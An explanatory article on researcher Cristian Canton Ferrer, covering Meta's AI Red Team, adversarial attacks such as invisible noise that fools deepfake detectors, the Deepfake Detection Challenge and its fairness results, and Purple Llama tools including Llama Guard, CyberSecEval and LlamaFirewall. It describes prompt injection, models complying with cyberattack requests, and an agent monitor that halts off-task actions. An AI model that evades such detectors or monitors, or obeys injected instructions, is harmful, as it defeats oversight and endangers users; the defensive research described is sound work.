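# Cristian Canton Ferrer on deepfake detection and Meta's Purple Llama

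## Who is Cristian Canton Ferrer, and what does an AI red team do?

Cristian Canton Ferrer is a computer-vision researcher, born in 1980 in Terrassa, near Barcelona. He has been associate director of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center since June 2025. Before that he spent about nine years at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. He worked there on software that finds harmful images and videos, managed the company's AI Red Team, and then headed engineering for responsible AI, the group that worked on the fairness, robustness and safety of Meta's models. During those years the company ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC), a contest held in 2019–2020, and began publishing Purple Llama, a set of safety tools, in December 2023.

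The work matters because large social networks rely on software to make many of the first decisions about harmful posts, and some of the people posting have good reason to learn how that software fails. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its failures before others do. Moderation software has to catch deepfakes, among other things. A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording that a neural network has made or altered so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. In the DFDC, the word refers only to a video with a swapped face. Canton's later work at Meta concerned Llama, the company's family of language models. The models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and modify them.

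### Career

Canton took a doctorate in computer vision at the Technical University of Catalonia. According to *Cristian Canton Ferrer*, a biography on the website of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, he then worked at Vicon in Oxford from 2009 to 2012, applying computer vision to visual effects for film, and at Microsoft Research in Redmond and Cambridge from 2012 to 2016. He joined Facebook's Community Integrity division in 2016, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's press release *BSC appoints Cristian Canton as associate director* (2025). He led its computer-vision team, which dealt with harmful content, misinformation and manipulated media. The release dates the AI Red Team to 2020 and his leadership of Responsible AI to 2021.

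These dates are consistent, with one exception. In *Cristian Canton*, an Ara interview about the new job, he recalled having to leave for the United States in 2009, but the university biography places him in Oxford that year. Most likely he was shortening the story, and he left Catalonia in 2009 but reached Redmond later. The press release's "more than 15 years in large corporations" is accurate only if the count starts with Vicon.

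Sources disagree more about his title than about his dates. RSA Conference's *Cristian Canton*, a speaker biography from a security conference, gives his title as "Engineering Head of Responsible AI", and The Org's *Cristian Canton*, a profile on an organisation-chart site, lists him as head of engineering from November 2021. Other biographies describe him as head of the whole Responsible AI organisation. Ara called him director of artificial intelligence at Meta's US headquarters, a title that no other account supports. The narrowest and safest description is head of engineering for responsible AI.

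The supercomputing centre announced his appointment on 2 June 2025. He succeeded Josep M. Martorell, who had held the post since 2016. The centre had more than 1,300 employees, including over 320 researchers on AI projects. Canton told Ara that he wanted to turn it into an AI centre because its AI work was scattered across separate research areas. He has also kept up his earlier subject. Ticket Tailor's event listing *AI in Action* announced an April 2026 talk by him in Barcelona on red teaming with large language models.

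### From filtering posts to attacking the filters

Canton came to red teaming from content filtering, and that work helps explain why red teams exist. In *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) described how a social network typically enforces its rules. They drew on their experience at Facebook but said they were not describing Facebook's own system. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, inspects each post as it arrives. If the classifier flags a post as a violation with very high confidence, the network may remove the post at once. If the confidence is lower, the network sends the post to trained human reviewers and may show it to fewer people in the meantime. Designers set the classifiers to favour recall, the share of violations that get flagged, and rely on the reviewers to catch false alarms.

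This differs from an ordinary engineering problem because the posts keep changing. Halevy and colleagues gave the example of a social network that removes a batch of violating posts and notifies the people who posted them. Many of those people broke the rules unwittingly and will stop. The rest may return with better ways to avoid detection, so the amount of violating content that gets through can rise in the days after a successful sweep. In most machine learning, such a rise would count as failure, but Halevy and colleagues told readers to expect it. This adaptation also makes past error rates a poor guide to future ones.

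People can evade a text detector in many ways. Some misspellings in posts are accidents, but others are meant to confuse the detector. Posts also arrive in over 100 languages, far too many to build a labelled dataset for each. One answer was to use a single multilingual model. Halevy and colleagues reported that XLM-R, trained on 100 languages, lost only 1.5% in accuracy on average against models specialised in one language. That is a good result, but it is an average over standard tasks, so it is weak evidence of how the model performs when writers try to evade it.

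The same gap exists for images. A classifier can be accurate on the pictures people ordinarily post and still fail on one that somebody has prepared to fool it. The 2020 survey printed photographs of marijuana and fried broccoli side by side, as a pair that a person might struggle to tell apart but a good vision system could. In *Abuses and misuses of AI*, a set of slides from 2020 or later, Canton Ferrer gave a less favorable example, which he marked as real. The first caption reads "objectionable content", at 99% confidence, and the next reads "safe content", at 95%.

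The Barcelona Supercomputing Center calls the AI Red Team that Canton created the industry's first. This is weak evidence, because the center is his new employer and offers no comparison with other companies. The 2020 date is better supported, since the slides list him as the team's research manager and cite papers from that year. According to RSA Conference, the team studied weaknesses arising from the use or misuse of AI, in connection with misinformation and election interference. The software engineer Joanna Bitton was a founding member. InfoconDB's *Joanna Bitton*, an entry in a database of conference talks, credits her with AugLy, a software library that alters audio, images, text and video and can be used to get them past classifiers.

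### Abuse and misuse

Canton Ferrer traced red teaming back to the devil's advocate of the Catholic Church and to the "tenth man" rule associated with the Yom Kippur War of 1973, which requires one member of a group to argue against whatever the others agree on. An AI red team applies the same practice to systems already in use. Its members look for feasible attacks, rank them, imagine the worst cases, bring in experts on every part of the system and persuade its owners to act. A separate "blue team" builds the defences.

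The slides divide the dangers into abuses and misuses. An abuse is an attack on the AI system itself that forces it into what Canton called a "calculated mistake". His first example is a famous one from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. An image classifier recognises a panda with 57.7% confidence. The attacker works out which tiny change to each pixel would push the network towards a wrong answer, then makes all those changes at once. No single change is visible, but together they make the classifier label the image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

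Adding noise to a digital file is only one way to attack a model. The slides also show altered road signs that a car's vision system misreads, and clothing that hides its wearer from an object detector. An attacker can also poison the training data, so that the model learns the wrong thing from the start. Even without any tampering, bias in a dataset can leave weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. One study in the slides found that a classifier recognised objects less well in some parts of the world.

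In a misuse, the AI works as its makers intended, but a person uses the result to do harm. Canton Ferrer used StyleGAN as an example, a program that produces photographs of people who do not exist. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one making images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. (Despite the shared word, an adversarial attack need not involve a GAN.) Such faces have legitimate uses in creative work, virtual characters and photo editing, but they have also appeared as profile pictures on fake social-media accounts.

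The slides also class deepfakes as misuse and describe two ways of making them. The pairwise method swaps the faces of two specific people and needs many photographs of both. The identity-free method needs only a few reference photographs of one person, whose face it can put on anybody. The difference is large for a forger, because many people have a few photographs of themselves online.

The distinction between misuse and abuse is less clear in practice than in theory. Images from a GAN often carry residues and frequency patterns that a platform can train a detector to find. Canton Ferrer cited an experiment by Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid in which a detector rated an invented face 87% likely to be fake. After they added noise so faint that the slide magnifies it a thousandfold, the rating fell to 1%. Making the face is a misuse of one system, and fooling the detector is an abuse of another.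 A competent forger will do both, so a platform worried about deepfakes has to consider how easily someone can fool its detector as well as how good the detector is.

### Ranking the risks

No team can deal with every attack at once. To put them in order, Canton Ferrer used a formula that is common in risk management:

AI risk = severity × likelihood

Severity covers harm to people, financial loss, leaked data, bad publicity, damage to the company's core metrics, and the cost and time of fixing the problem. Likelihood depends on how easily someone could discover the attack, how much it would cost to carry out, and how motivated attackers would be.

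The following numbers are invented for illustration. Severity runs from 0 to 10, and likelihood is the chance that the attack happens within a year.

| Attack | Severity | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially computed noise hides a violent video from a filter | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A simple visual trick hides a banned advertisement | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| The noise attack, after someone publishes a free tool for it | 8 | 0.6 | 4.8 |

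At first, the advertisement trick deserves attention before the noise attack, even though it does half as much damage. Once the free tool appears, the noise attack moves to the top of the list because far more people can carry it out, although a successful one does no more damage than before.

The formula is more useful for starting a discussion about priorities than for measuring risk. The slides give no common scale for adding bad publicity to harm to a child, and a rare disaster can score the same as a frequent nuisance. Likelihood is also hard to estimate because an attacker who finds one route closed will try another, so the probabilities change as soon as the company acts on them. Canton made a related point with the Red Queen from *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

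### Prevention and mitigation

Prevention is the work done before an attack. One form is asking outside experts, and the example in the slides is the DFDC. Another is watching for distribution shift, the difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use.

A third is the "risk-a-thon", a name on the pattern of "hackathon", in which the participants hunt for ways to make a system fail. For a deepfake detector Canton Ferrer listed four lines of attack:

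- fakes of a kind the detector has not learned to recognise
- adversarial noise
- faces from groups the training data may have neglected, such as people with burns or vitiligo
- make-up, scarves, hats and the like

The last two need no mathematics. The third also matters for fairness, because a detector trained on few examples of scarred skin might classify a genuine video of a burn survivor as fake.

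Canton conceded that preventing every attack is unfeasible, which leaves mitigation, or limiting the damage once something has gone wrong. He illustrated this with the duct-tape repair on the Apollo 17 mission. He advised teams to prepare responses to the worst risks they had left open, to build defences that can learn from a handful of new examples, and to coordinate where one attack might hit several products. Mitigation can lower severity in the formula because he counted response time and repair costs as part of it. In the example above, a fix ready in advance might cut the severity of the noise attack from 8 to 4 and its risk from 4.8 to 2.4, even if the attack remained just as common.

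All of this depends on the company still running the system and being able to change it. With an open-weight model, Meta can publish a repaired version but cannot make people who downloaded the old one switch.

### The reorganisation of November 2023

In November 2023 the news site The Information reported, from an internal post, that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team. Gursimran Kaur of Reuters relayed the report, adding that most of the staff would join the generative AI team Meta had formed that February. Meta then confirmed the move the same day. In Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023), a spokesperson said that some members would go to AI infrastructure instead and that the move aimed to bring staff closer to product development. The spokesperson also said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

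The dispersal is well established, but its effect on Canton's group is unclear because neither report mentions him or the AI Red Team. Fourteen months later, ELLIS Unimore's *Seminar from Cristian Canton Ferrer*, an announcement of a talk in Modena, still listed him as head of Responsible AI at Meta. However, its biography matches the one at UPF word for word, so the two pages count as one piece of evidence, and an old text may have been reused. The abstract is more informative because it describes a talk on Llama 3 and the efforts to make that model more responsible, which suggests that by January 2025 his work had followed the company into generative AI.

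Bitton's career is consistent with this, since InfoconDB lists her in Meta's trust and safety group for generative AI, but one engineer's move doesn't show what happened to the whole team. The red team may not have been part of Responsible AI when that group was broken up, and an undated RSA Conference biography describes Canton's own role in it as a past one.

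## What did the Deepfake Detection Challenge find?

The winning detectors in the Deepfake Detection Challenge did well on face swaps that Facebook had made for the contest but poorly on videos from the internet. Canton Ferrer led the project at Facebook and was the last author on both papers about the data.

### Why Facebook ran it

Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, said the contest grew out of a meeting with Canton's AI Red Team. He said on Facebook's technology site that people making deepfakes were using published AI research, while researchers were spending little time on detection. He told Kahn (2020), in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*, that deepfakes were "not currently a big issue" on the company's platforms, but that he wanted to prepare for them.

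Canton's own explanation was a shortage of data. In Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019), he said detection research depended on "large-scale, close-to-reality, useful, and freely available datasets". Because none existed, he said, "we've had to create it from scratch". Earlier collections mostly contained swapped faces from YouTube clips and featured few people, who had not agreed to be included. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues noted that detectors trained on FaceForensics++, one of the best known of these collections, usually failed on real deepfakes.

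Facebook announced the contest in September 2019 with Microsoft, several universities and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. The contest opened that December with $1 million in prizes and closed at the end of March 2020.

### How Facebook made the fakes

A trial version of the dataset came out in October 2019. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019) described about 5,000 clips of 66 paid actors, who had all agreed to let Facebook alter their faces. The team used two face-swapping methods and kept the details from entrants, as a real forger would. About 68% of the actors were white and 74% were women, and the team promised a more varied group for the full version.

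For that version Facebook filmed 3,426 people, indoors and outdoors, without professional lighting or make-up. It used 960 of them in the finished dataset of 128,154 clips, of which 104,500 are fake. Nobody in the training clips appears in the test clips, so a detector could not succeed by memorising faces. The data were free, but Canton told VentureBeat (2019) that only teams who accepted a licence could have them.

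Most of the fakes came from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. To swap the faces of two people, Ana and Ben, the forger trains one encoder on pictures of both and two decoders, one that rebuilds only Ana's face and one that rebuilds only Ben's. Because the encoder is shared, it learns to record what their pictures have in common, such as pose and lighting, while each decoder learns what one person looks like. The forger then encodes a frame of Ana and runs the code through Ben's decoder, which produces Ben's face in Ana's pose and lighting. Other software blends the new face into the original frame.

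This is the pairwise method that Canton described in his slides, and each pair takes about a day on one graphics processor. An initial group of 857 people allowed more than 360,000 pairs, which would have needed almost 1,000 years of processor time. Facebook instead paired people who looked alike, which also made better fakes, and trained 6,683 models in 18 years of processor time. It added fakes from several other methods, including three based on GANs, but these generally looked worse.

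Facebook then altered about 79% of the test clips, for example by blurring them, lowering their resolution or laying text and pictures over them. A flower-crown filter that covers part of the forehead confused detectors more than any other overlay. A dog filter was among the easiest to handle, even though it hides the nose and mouth.

Entrants could check their progress on a public test of 4,000 clips. To choose the winners, Facebook ran each entrant's code on 10,000 clips that entrants never saw, half of which were fake. Half of the 10,000 clips showed new actors, and the rest came from the internet. Facebook included make-up tutorials and paintings because they might fool a detector. It also put the logos of deepfake YouTube channels on genuine clips only, to expose any model that had learned, against the contest rules, to associate those logos with fakes.

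### Why 95% precision can mean 15%

Precision is the share of flagged clips that are truly fake. A test in which half the clips are fake makes precision look much better than it would be on a social network, where almost every video is genuine. The preview paper therefore introduced weighted precision:

wP = TP / (TP + α × FP)

TP is the number of fakes the detector flags, and FP is the number of genuine videos it flags by mistake. The weight α is the ratio of genuine videos to fakes on the network, divided by the same ratio in the test.

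A hypothetical detector is tested on 5,000 fakes and 5,000 genuine clips. It correctly flags 90% of the fakes (4,500) and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine clips (250).

| α | False alarms after weighting | Weighted precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the test itself) | 250 | 95% |
| 100 | 25,000 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000,000 | 0.002% |

The detector is the same in every row. At α = 100, about 17 of every 20 clips it flags are genuine. To bring weighted precision back to 50%, its designers would have to cut false alarms from 250 to 45, or 0.9% of the genuine clips.

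Dolhansky and colleagues thought a realistic α for the preview data might be 40 million, but they used 100 because the preview had so few genuine clips that, at a higher weight, a few errors would change the result greatly. For similar reasons, Facebook reported weighted precision but ranked the entrants by log loss.

### The results

The contest drew 2,114 teams and scored their detectors by log loss, which is the average penalty across all clips. The penalty for each clip is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer, so confident mistakes are penalized most. A detector that answers 50% every time scores about 0.69, and roughly 40% of the final submissions did worse.

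Selim Seferbekov, a machine learning engineer, won first place and $500,000. His software found the face in each frame and passed it to EfficientNet, a standard image-recognition network. During training, he hid parts of the faces so that the network could not depend on a single feature. The five winners scored as follows on the hidden test.

| Team | All clips | Actor clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|
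| Selim Seferbekov | 0.428 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 0.428 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 0.435 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 0.437 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

A detector would score 0.198 if it gave the correct answer a probability of 82% on every clip, and 0.661 if it gave it only 52%. NTechLab had the best score of the five on the actor clips, but on the internet clips it would have done slightly better by answering 50% every time.

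Press coverage mostly reported one number, 65% accuracy. It comes from Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), which reports accuracies of 65.18% for Seferbekov's model on the whole hidden test and 82.56% for the best model on the public test. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) repeats both numbers but calls them average precision, which is a different measure.

The 65% accuracy figure probably describes only the internet half of the clips. Suppose Seferbekov's detector classified 90% of the actor clips correctly, which would be unremarkable given its log loss of 0.198 on them. To average 65% overall, it would have classified only 40% of the internet clips correctly. That is worse than chance, but its log loss on those clips was slightly better than chance. This is an inference from the scores, and both of the company's pages give the figure for all 10,000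 clips.

### Did the detectors generalise?

Dolhansky and colleagues concluded that a detector trained only on DFDC clips can generalise to real deepfakes. Given one random fake and one random genuine clip from the internet, the best model gave the fake the higher score about 73% of the time. (This is its AUC, and guessing would score 50%.) This result is compatible with a log loss close to guessing, because a model can rank clips fairly well and still have a poor log loss if some of its mistakes are very confident.

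The paper also notes that models that scored well on the actor clips tended to do well on the internet clips. Among the five winners, the ranking on the actor clips was nearly the reverse of the ranking on the internet clips, partly because their total scores were almost equal, so a team that did better on one half had to do worse on the other.

Whether 73% is useful depends on how many fakes a platform wants to catch. When Seferbekov's detector was set to catch only 10% of the internet fakes, 98% of its flags were correct. When it was set to catch 90%, precision fell to 54%, barely better than the 50% from flagging every clip, and it would have flagged about three-quarters of the genuine clips too. With α = 100, the two precisions become roughly 33% and 1%. So the detectors learned something that carried over to real deepfakes, but a platform could not have used them to find most of the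 fakes without giving its reviewers an unmanageable number of genuine videos. Facebook told Kahn that generalising to unseen techniques was "still a hard and open research problem".

A harsher article in the trade press, Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge*, found few if any useful insights in the contest and complained that some of the main outcomes were hard to interpret. The second complaint is fair, given the confusion over the 65%. But the contest did measure how much worse good detectors perform on unfamiliar videos, which a team can't learn by testing a model only on its own data.

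ID R&D, a biometrics company with two entries in the top ten, took the opposite view. The company's president, Alexey Khitrov, said in Biometric Update's *Deepfake challenge results show industry leaders are ready to protect public* that the industry could already stop "the vast majority of the fakes" on social media. His colleague Konstantin Simonchik argued that detectors would do much better in ordinary conditions, because Facebook had made the hidden test harder with changes such as lower frame rates and resolution. The scores don't support this explanation, because Facebook had also altered most of the actor clips and the detectors did well on those. Distribution shift between Facebook's fakes and other people's is a better explanation.

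### Facebook's own detector

Schroepfer told Kahn that Facebook would borrow ideas from the winner but not use the same software, partly because people could study it and learn to trick it. By November 2020 the company was using its own detector. According to Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020), the detector combined eight EfficientNet-based networks trained on DFDC videos. Whenever Facebook found a new kind of deepfake, it used GANs to produce similar examples and trained the detector on them.

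This is a sensible response to distribution shift, but it begins only after the system has caught a first example. Facebook gave no error rates in the announcement, so its claim that the detector was "state-of-the-art" is hard to assess. Fortune (2021) reported that researchers from Facebook and Michigan State University had reached 70% accuracy on an important benchmark. The best earlier method was 1% more accurate but needed far more computing power.

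### Casual Conversations and skin tone

Canton's team had kept records of the people it filmed, so it could test for one weakness on his risk-a-thon list, faces from neglected groups. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021), again with Canton as last author, presented Casual Conversations, a set of 45,186 unaltered videos of 3,011 paid participants in five US cities. Each video shows a person talking about everyday topics for about a minute.

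The participants stated their own age and gender, whereas in most earlier datasets other people or software had guessed these from appearance. Eight annotators voted on each person's apparent skin tone using the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (pale skin that always burns) to type VI (very dark skin that never burns). Facebook's licence allows researchers to use the labelled data to test models but not to train them.

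Because Facebook had built some of the DFDC clips from these recordings, Hazirbas and colleagues could match 4,945 clips in the hidden test with the labels. The winners' log losses by skin type were:

| Team | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.147 | 0.180 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.208 | 0.265 |
| WM | 0.110 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.146 | 0.183 | 0.202 |
| NTechLab | 0.142 | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.099 | 0.176 | 0.209 |
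| Eighteen Years Old | 0.143 | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.144 | 0.177 | 0.209 |
| The Medics | 0.164 | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.219 |

All five teams did worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest. The authors described the increase on darker skin as dramatic, which fits Seferbekov's scores better than those of the Medics, who did worst on skin type III. Every team also did better on type IV than on type III, so scores did not steadily worsen as skin got darker.

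All five detectors classified the same 38 genuine clips as fake. In 19 of those clips, the person had skin of type V or VI, though people with those skin types make up only about a third of Casual Conversations. Thirty-eight clips are a small sample, but a platform that relied on such detectors could suppress genuine videos of dark-skinned people more often than those of others. The paper suggests that the training data may have been unbalanced, and that the face-finding software detectors depend on may work less well for some groups.

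The problem also appeared when the same researchers tested three programs that guess a person's gender. The most precise of them, LightFace, fell from 62% precision on type II skin to 42% on type VI.

The dataset has limits that its makers acknowledged: it covers only one country, and the Fitzpatrick scale has three types for white skin but only one for black skin. Meta released a second version in 2023. Skin tone made Seferbekov's detector less fair, with a difference of 0.12 between the lightest and darkest skin, but the source of the video affected its performance far more, with a difference of 0.46 between actor clips and internet clips.

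### How well detectors work now

Canton Ferrer's later public comments on deepfakes are broader and less specific than his remarks in 2019. The abstract for his keynote, in *Deep Fakes*, is undated but comes from his time as head of Responsible AI. It describes a talk on the history of manipulated media up to generative AI, along with "pressing issues and future directions", but does not assess detection. The wider scope reflects a change in how forgeries are made. A forger no longer needs to start with a video and swap the face, because generative models can make the whole scene or change only the lips and the voice.

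In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material of this kind. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, on social media or on TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages.

Freely available detectors did very badly. GenConViT, the best of the three main video models, had an average AUC of 0.96 on four older datasets, including the DFDC. On the 2024 videos it scored 0.63, and the other two scored 0.50 and 0.51, about the same as guessing. Extra training on part of the new collection raised GenConViT's accuracy to 75%. The best commercial detectors reached 78% on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio.

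The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. The other figures may be lower than they would be in everyday use, since people tend to submit clips they can't judge for themselves. False alarms are still a problem because fakes are rare. The best commercial video detector had a precision of 77%, which would drop to about 3% if real videos were 100 times as common relative to fakes as they were in the test. The best image detector's precision was 99%, which would drop to about 50% under the same assumption, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

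Many of the failures involved things the DFDC had left out. Before the extra training, video detectors were 31 percentage points less accurate when only some of the faces in a clip were fake, and 17 points less accurate when the forger had changed something other than a face. Background music, which a forger can add in seconds, lowered the accuracy of audio detectors by 18 points even after extra training.

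Chandra and colleagues tested the commercial products as they stood in December 2024, so their figures are two years old, and both detectors and generators have changed since. Human viewers are no better off. ElHuffPost's *El mayor experto del mundo en detectar falsificaciones admite que ya no* (June 2026) reported that Hany Farid, the forensics expert whose work Canton cited in his slides, no longer trusts his own eyes to tell real from fake.

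This weakens the usual arrangement in which software flags a video and a person decides, at least if the person only watches the video. Chandra and colleagues estimated that trained analysts could classify at least 90% of their collection correctly, based on how often their own labellers agreed. But those labellers first searched for the original source of each item and checked whether it was trustworthy. Meta had similarly recommended after the contest that researchers look at a video's context and provenance as well as its images.

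## How do the Purple Llama tools work, and what was Canton's part in them?

Purple Llama began with two releases. Llama Guard is a safeguard model that checks what people send to a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. CyberSecEval is a set of tests for security risks in models that write code. Canton did not co-write the paper on either release, and there is little evidence that he had a smaller role.

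### The launch

Meta announced the project on 7 December 2023, the month after it confirmed it was dispersing the Responsible AI team. By then, people had downloaded Llama models more than 100 million times. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) promised developers free tools and tests for both research and commercial products. The name comes from computer security, where a purple team does the work of both a red team and a blue team. CyberSecEval is closer to red-team work and Llama Guard to blue-team work.

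Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) lists 20 partners, including AWS, Google Cloud, Hugging Face, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. Many of them had also backed the launch of Llama 2 that July. Meta didn't explain what each would contribute, so the list is better evidence of goodwill than of joint work.

The next day, the programmer Simon Willison criticised how the release handled prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. Willison (2023), in *8th December 2023*, complained that the release mentioned this attack only once, in a developer guide, and wrongly described it as an attempt to get round content restrictions. The Llama Guard paper acknowledges that prompt injection might defeat the model, but neither tool gave developers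 a defence against it or a way to test for it.

### How Llama Guard judges a message

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Llama Guard on the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, to keep running costs low. Because Llama Guard is a language model, developers give it instructions in ordinary text. These contain a list of harm categories, the conversation, a request to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's answer, and the format for the verdict.

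A guide to the current version, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, includes a harmless example. A user asks a chatbot what colour an apple is, and the chatbot answers that it is red. The user then asks about the sky, and the chatbot answers that it is blue. A developer who wants to check the second answer before showing it would proceed as follows:

1. The developer's software writes out 14 categories, from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (code interpreter abuse).
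2. It adds the whole conversation, including the part about the apple, because earlier messages can change what an answer means.
3. It asks for a verdict on the chatbot's last message only.
4. Llama Guard returns the word "safe", and the software shows the answer to the user.

If the answer had broken the rules in the first two categories, Llama Guard would have returned "unsafe" and, on a second line, "S1,S2". The software could then have blocked the answer. The model also assigns a probability to the first word of its output, so a developer who wants fewer false alarms can block only answers rated very likely to be unsafe.

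A question and its answer can get different verdicts. In an example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning. According to Inan and colleagues, existing moderation tools did not treat checking questions and checking answers as separate tasks.

Developers can also replace the categories with their own, which requires the model to follow the list it is given instead of the one used most often in training. Inan and colleagues therefore took some unsafe training examples, removed the violated categories from the list, and changed the correct verdict to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them.

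### Training and scores

The training data began with prompts that the AI company Anthropic had published. A Llama model wrote answers, some of them helpful and some of them refusals, and Meta's in-house red team labelled the resulting 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers. About 10,500 pairs, or three-quarters, were used for training, and the rest became a test set.

The table compares Llama Guard with two existing moderation tools, OpenAI's and Perspective. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise a tool stays as it catches more of the harmful items. A perfect tool scores 1.

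| Tool | Meta's test: prompts | Meta's test: answers | OpenAI's test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's test is not very informative, because it had trained on data with the same categories and labellers, while the other two tools had no category for illegal drugs or weapons. On prompts about drugs, OpenAI's tool scored 0.085 against Llama Guard's 0.944. Some categories also had few test prompts. The full collection has only 89 prompts about suicide and self-harm, so about two dozen of them would have been in the test.

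Llama Guard's lead shrinks to 0.04 on ToxicChat, which is a fairer comparison because none of the three tools was trained on it. On OpenAI's own test, Llama Guard came slightly behind until the researchers added two to four examples of each category to its instructions, which raised its score to 0.872. This is good evidence that developers can adapt the model without retraining it.

Inan and colleagues also compared Llama Guard with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, on the prompts in Meta's test. GPT-4 caught 95% of the harmful prompts and Llama Guard caught 86%, but 88% of Llama Guard's flags were correct, compared with 72% of GPT-4's. This is a strong result for a small model that anyone can run, though the test again used Meta's own categories.

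### How CyberSecEval tests code

Programmers accept a lot of code from language models, and some of it contains weaknesses that an attacker could use. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) uses a detector built from 189 rules to measure how often models write such code. Each rule describes a pattern associated with insecure code, and together the rules cover 50 kinds of weakness in eight programming languages. One well-known example is a C command that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space available.

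The researchers first ran the detector on public code to find insecure passages written by human programmers. They then gave the tested model the ten lines before each passage and asked it to continue. In a second version of the test, they had a language model turn each passage into a plain request for code that does the same job. In both versions, the detector checked the tested model's code.

Bhatt and colleagues checked the detector by hand on 50 pieces of code per language. Its precision was 96% and its recall 79%, so it rarely raised a false alarm but missed about a fifth of the insecure code. Across seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families, it flagged 30% of the outputs. If it was as accurate on the full set as on the sample, the true share of insecure outputs was about 36% (0.30 × 0.96 / 0.79). These figures don't estimate the rate in everyday programming, because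 every test started from a place where a person had already made a mistake.

The best-known finding is that models better at coding tended to write more insecure code. Bhatt and colleagues suggested that better models also learn the bad habits in their training data more thoroughly. That may be true, but they measured coding ability by how closely a model's code resembled the original, and the original was insecure. A model that reproduced it exactly would score well on ability and badly on security, so the method would produce some of this pattern by itself.

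### How CyberSecEval tests help with attacks

The other half of CyberSecEval measures how often a model complies when asked to help with a cyberattack. Security professionals wrote sentence fragments, software combined them into requests, and a Llama model reworded the results. This produced 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten categories in a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

Each model answered every request three times. A simple program picked out the refusals. For the remaining answers, one Llama model described how the answer might help an attacker, and a Code Llama model then decided whether it was harmful. Bhatt and colleagues compared 465 of these automatic verdicts with their own and found a precision of 94% and a recall of 84%. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of such requests, points out that Bhatt and colleagues did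 not report how often human labellers agreed with one another, which makes it hard to know how much to trust the 94%.

The models complied with an average of 53% of the requests according to the paper's summary, or 52% according to its main text. Code Llama models complied more often than ordinary Llama 2 models. The models refused most often when a request concerned hiding an intruder's presence or running hostile code, and least often for ambiguous tasks such as finding out which machines are on a network.

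Network administrators also do that last task. Bhatt and colleagues wanted to test openly malicious requests, but some of their sample fragments describe the user as a researcher or security tester. Part of the 53% is therefore help that an honest professional might have wanted, though it counts as a failure in the score.

### Later versions

Meta extended Llama Guard from English to other languages and then to images. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists eight supported languages, and *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* describes a model that judges images together with text. Llama Guard 4, the latest version on Meta's developer site, handles both multiple languages and images, and has 12 billion parameters. *Sharing new open source protection tools* (2025) announced it that April.

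Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. Each of Scout's specialised layers has one component that handles every input and sixteen that each handle only some inputs. Meta deleted the sixteen, then trained the remaining model on data from the earlier Llama Guard models and some new examples.

The same announcement introduced LlamaFirewall, which protects agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, combined three defences:

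- PromptGuard 2, a small model that scans incoming text for attempts to manipulate the agent
- AlignmentCheck, a large model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions and stops it if they drift away from what the user asked for
- CodeShield, a set of rules that finds insecure code before it reaches the user

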